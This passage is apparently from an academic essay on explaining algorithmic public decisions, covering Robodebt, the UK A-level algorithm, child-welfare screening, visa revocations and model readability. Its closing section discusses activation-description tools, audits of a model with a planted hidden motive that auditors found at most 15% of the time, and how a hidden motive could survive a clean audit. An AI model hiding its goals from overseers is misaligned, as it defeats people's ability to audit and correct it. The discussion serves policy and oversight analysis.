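| 1 | Over 50% | None |
| 2 | Over 33% | The 200 who are often absent |
| 13 | Over 7.1% | All 1,000 |

The model's scores are the same in every row, so an explanation of the scores can't reveal which weight the district chose or why.

Coyle doubts that making goals explicit is always good for politics, because compromises often depend on leaving contradictions unstated. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. Coyle would therefore make institutions trustworthy before letting machines decide. The need for vague compromises is a good reason not to automate some decisions. But once a government has automated a decision, somebody has already replaced the compromise with a precise goal, and keeping that goal quiet only prevents the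 public from objecting to it.

### Justifying a whole system

Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, argues that governments owe the public a *system-level justification*. Officials would defend the entire decision system, including its data, its staff and its results, by appealing to political values. Pamuk lists five things they could justify, which in the school district would answer these questions:

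| What officials could justify | Question in the school district |
|---|---|
| One decision | Why did this student get an offer of help? |
| The decision rule | How much do absences count? |
| The goal | Why predict dropout and not, say, poverty? |
| The training | Which records did developers use, and how accurate is the model? |
| The effects on society | Which students benefit, and which does the system miss? |

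Surrogates, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations mostly address the decision and the rule, but Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the goal, the training and the effects. In the school district, every student who gets an offer could receive the accurate explanation "you are often absent". Yet the system misses 20 of the 100 night workers who drop out, but 38 of the 40 other dropouts. Nobody could discover this from the explanations, because the students the system misses never receive one.

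Pamuk also warns that technical explanations can give governments and experts more power over people. Suppose a child protection agency told parents that they could keep their child if they moved house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and they couldn't question why moving mattered. Most people also can't interpret published attributions, so they depend on experts, who often work for the company that built the system.

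Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also argues that the public needs explanations of decision systems. According to Lazar, people who govern others need a good purpose, but they must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, and citizens must be able to check both. If a town secretly selected 100 residents to issue fines for littering and kept no record of their names, none of them could prove that they were a real litter constable, so Lazar thinks the town would have failed to give them any authority.

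On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individuals they make decisions about. The explanation should let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether officials are using their power properly. This doesn't require a detailed account of the model's inner workings.

Lazar's main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It spread people's income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no income and were entitled to benefits. A class action against the government revealed that the scheme used this rule, which the government had no right to apply.

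### Grades, child welfare and visas

Pamuk tests the idea on three government systems. In 2020, because of the pandemic, the UK canceled its A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. An algorithm assigned grades instead, using teachers' rankings of their students and each school's past results. Roughly speaking, if one student in 30 at a school usually got the top grade, a class of 30 would get one top grade however many of its students deserved it. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected. The algorithm exempted small classes, which are common at private schools.

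From a counterfactual explanation, a student would have learned that a higher rank would have meant a better grade. This was true, but it would have encouraged the students the system treated most unfairly to blame themselves. The public learned more from the government's account of its goals, which were to prevent grade inflation and keep each school's results close to its past ones. The government abandoned the grades, and two senior officials resigned.

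Pamuk argues that the government's explanations triggered the protests. The grades would probably have caused an uproar anyway, but the explanations helped people see which choices made the grades unfair and which officials were responsible. Pamuk acknowledges that the algorithm was a fixed formula, not a learned model. Robodebt also used a fixed formula, so although these cases are good evidence that the public needs to know a system's goals and rules, they don't show that officials can justify a model nobody understands.

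Pamuk also uses the A-level algorithm to criticize Lazar. The education secretary had authorized the algorithm, it followed consistent rules, and it didn't discriminate by any legally protected characteristic. People objected because it favored private schools, which is a political complaint and not a procedural one. But Lazar also wants officials to reveal the value judgments in a system's design so that citizens can reject them. Those judgments would include prioritizing the prevention of grade inflation over fairness to individual students.

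Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been much more open. Its screening tool scores the risk to each child reported to the authorities, and staff use the score when deciding whether to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about the results. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its scores and concluded that staff had reduced them by distrusting the tool.

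Pamuk objects that this dispute has stayed among academics, because officials have never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families most affected. Such a defense would let families judge which disparities the county was willing to accept, though statisticians would still have to settle what the tool did.

The third case is "Catch and Revoke", a US policy announced in March 2025. The State Department uses AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and then revokes visas. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half, but the government didn't explain how it was using the AI.

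Pamuk imagines a counterfactual explanation that lists phrases the student should have avoided, which would discourage other students from speaking freely. An attribution might show that verses from the Quran counted heavily, but not whether there was a good reason for this. The public would learn more from how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose posts they trained the system on, and how many wrongful revocations the government would accept to catch one real supporter.

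These are sensible questions, but the government hasn't answered them. Knowing which kind of explanation is best also doesn't give citizens a way to get it. Pamuk accepts that system-level justification works only with an engaged public and effective ways to sanction officials.

### Whether good results are enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked. Alex London, whose argument Buijsman reviews, concludes that people should judge algorithms as they judge drugs, by testing whether they work. Buijsman replies that a drug is different from the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still explain why they chose it for a particular patient.

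Lazar has a stronger reply for public policy. Researchers can test a medical system in a randomized trial, and patients and doctors usually want the same thing. Governments often use algorithms where neither condition holds. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicted a new arrest, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have been arrested if released.

Robbins argues that explanations of important decisions are useful only if people already know which reasons are acceptable, in which case they could write those reasons into an ordinary program. But recognizing good reasons is easier than writing complete rules. As Buijsman points out, most people can tell whether someone drives well without being able to describe exactly how to drive.

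Krishnan considers several purposes of explanation and argues that other methods can serve them. Buijsman answers each point:

| Purpose | Krishnan's alternative | Buijsman's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying belief in an output | Evidence that the system is reliable | It may still fail in unusual cases |
| Finding discrimination | Compare results between groups and examine the training data | Largely right, though explanations may help |
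| Settling disagreements between a person and a model | Find out which features each relied on | People also need to know who used them well |

Krishnan does allow that scientists may need explanations to discover causes, and that the public may refuse to accept opaque systems.

Krishnan's alternatives, like the disclosures Pamuk wants from officials, would include publishing the accuracy of the school district's model and comparing its errors between groups of students. The two proposals differ mainly over the model's goal, which good performance can't justify. Even if the model predicted dropout perfectly, the district might do more good by finding out which families need money.

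### Incentives for secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people often overstate how much technical complexity prevents disclosure. Even if nobody can follow a model's calculations, its owner can still reveal its objective and training data. Cofone and Strandburg are more concerned about owners who choose secrecy. They treat opacity as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts on another's behalf has different interests and can hide what they do. In their account, the public is the principal and the organizations that use algorithms are its agents.

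These organizations often defend secrecy by claiming that people would otherwise game the system. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of this only if four conditions hold:

1. The model measures what it is meant to measure imperfectly enough to leave room for manipulation.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
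4. The change improves their result without making them more deserving of it.

If the school district announced that it gave grants to students who were often absent, some students might skip school to get one. That case would meet all four conditions. But the district could safely publish its goal, its training data and its error rates, because nobody could game those.

Companies also claim trade secrecy, which can encourage innovation by preventing competitors from copying an expensive product for free. This argument is weak when a government builds a system itself or orders it to its own specification, because the public has already paid for the innovation.

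Cofone and Strandburg propose using error rates to decide when an organization must disclose more. Large differences between groups, or between types of error, would create a presumption in favor of disclosure, which the organization could try to rebut. The district's system misses 20% of dropouts who work nights and 95% of other dropouts, so the district would have to explain the gap or reveal more about how it designed the system.

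The proposal is practical because a regulator could apply it without understanding the model, but it requires trustworthy data on errors. The district didn't record who worked nights, so it wouldn't know about this gap unless someone made it check.

### Accuracy and readability in public policy

Officials might avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a readable model. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues used two tasks to test what officials would lose by doing so. One was to predict which of about 1,000 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer tutoring to up to a quarter of all the students. The other was to identify which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, were worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of all the houses.

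The researchers measured overall accuracy. They also measured *precision*, the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct, in the quarter of cases it ranked highest. Precision matters more when tutors or inspectors are limited.

| Task | Measure | Best readable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Students | Precision in the top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
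| Houses | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The readable models did about as well as the opaque ones, except on precision for houses. If assessors inspected a quarter of the houses, a difference of seven percentage points would mean about 380 more inspections of houses that really were above the threshold. Other research suggests that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. INSEAD Knowledge describes a comparison on nearly 100 datasets, in which the readable model was as accurate on almost 70% of them.

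Bell and colleagues asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate to predict what a model would do and to name its most important feature. Each person saw one readable model and one opaque one, along with a list of how much each feature mattered overall. People's performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model, and they found the readable ones more confusing. For example, people who saw a decision tree often assumed that the top feature was the most important, even when it wasn't.

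Like the apartment experiments, this is evidence that a readable model doesn't guarantee understanding. But the opaque model participants saw was a random forest, whose precision on houses was 0.78, no better than the decision tree's. The study therefore didn't test how well people understood the most accurate model. Some participants also misunderstood the question about the most important feature and answered it for the individual case.

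The participants' tasks were also very different from the decisions policymakers make. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) recommends testing whether explanations improve policy outcomes rather than asking users what they think of the explanations. For the school district, this would mean comparing dropout rates between schools whose staff receive explanations and schools whose staff don't.

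A government may have reason to use an interpretable model even if it is less accurate. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability doesn't directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. A slightly less accurate model might lead to better decisions if staff can spot its mistakes.

### Public reasons for trusting AI-based science

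Governments often rely on scientific results that they can't check, and scientists increasingly produce such results with opaque models. Inkeri Koskinen argues that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how anyone can trust this kind of science. In Koskinen's view, science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their work. If a researcher has classified a large set of data, someone must be able to explain the criteria on request. Nobody can do this when an opaque model did the classifying. Koskinen denies that explainers provide the missing reasons, because other researchers still can't check whether each classification was acceptable.

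Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that this standard would rule out trust in human scientists too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease might point to plaques on a brain scan and mention her training and past accuracy. These are good public reasons, although neither she nor anyone else knows everything that influenced her judgment. Peters argues that an opaque model with an explainer could offer similar reasons. Its developers can hide the features the explainer highlights to see whether the model's performance falls, and they can compare several explainers. Trust can then vary with how much uncertainty remains.

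Peters is right that full transparency is too much to ask. But the comparison with the neuroradiologist is weaker than it seems, because her colleagues can hold her to the reasons she gives, as with the recruiter in Peters's earlier argument. No one is accountable for a heatmap unless its developers stand by it. Hiding a feature from the model to see whether its output changes is also a better way to check an explanation than comparing explanation methods, which can all agree and still be wrong.

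Koskinen's worry is therefore most serious when developers haven't tested their explanations or won't take responsibility for them. Policymakers who can't judge the science can still ask developers about both.

### Activation descriptions as "thoughts"

Policymakers may learn about explainers mainly from the news. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in English. Anthropic announced them as a way of turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, and media outlets then reported that the method converted AI models' thoughts into language or revealed what large models actually think. According to Šekrst and Geld, this wording came from the announcement and doesn't appear in the technical paper.

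The announcement also warned that the descriptions can be wrong, but readers can easily overlook this next to the word "thoughts", which suggests that the model itself is speaking.

Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could treat a description of a model as the model's own testimony. If an explainer writes, "The model is hiding its goal from the user," the regulator might take this as a confession, and a company could face an investigation because of something the explainer made up. Readers could also mistake such sentences for evidence that the model is conscious.

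A regulator could make the opposite mistake by treating the absence of any such sentence as proof of innocence. Each of the autoencoders for the three Claude models reads only one layer, so it can miss information that the model holds elsewhere. In the audits of a model with a planted motive, auditors who had the tool but not the training data succeeded at most 15% of the time. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden motive, that such motives are as hard to find as the planted one, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still

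$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$$
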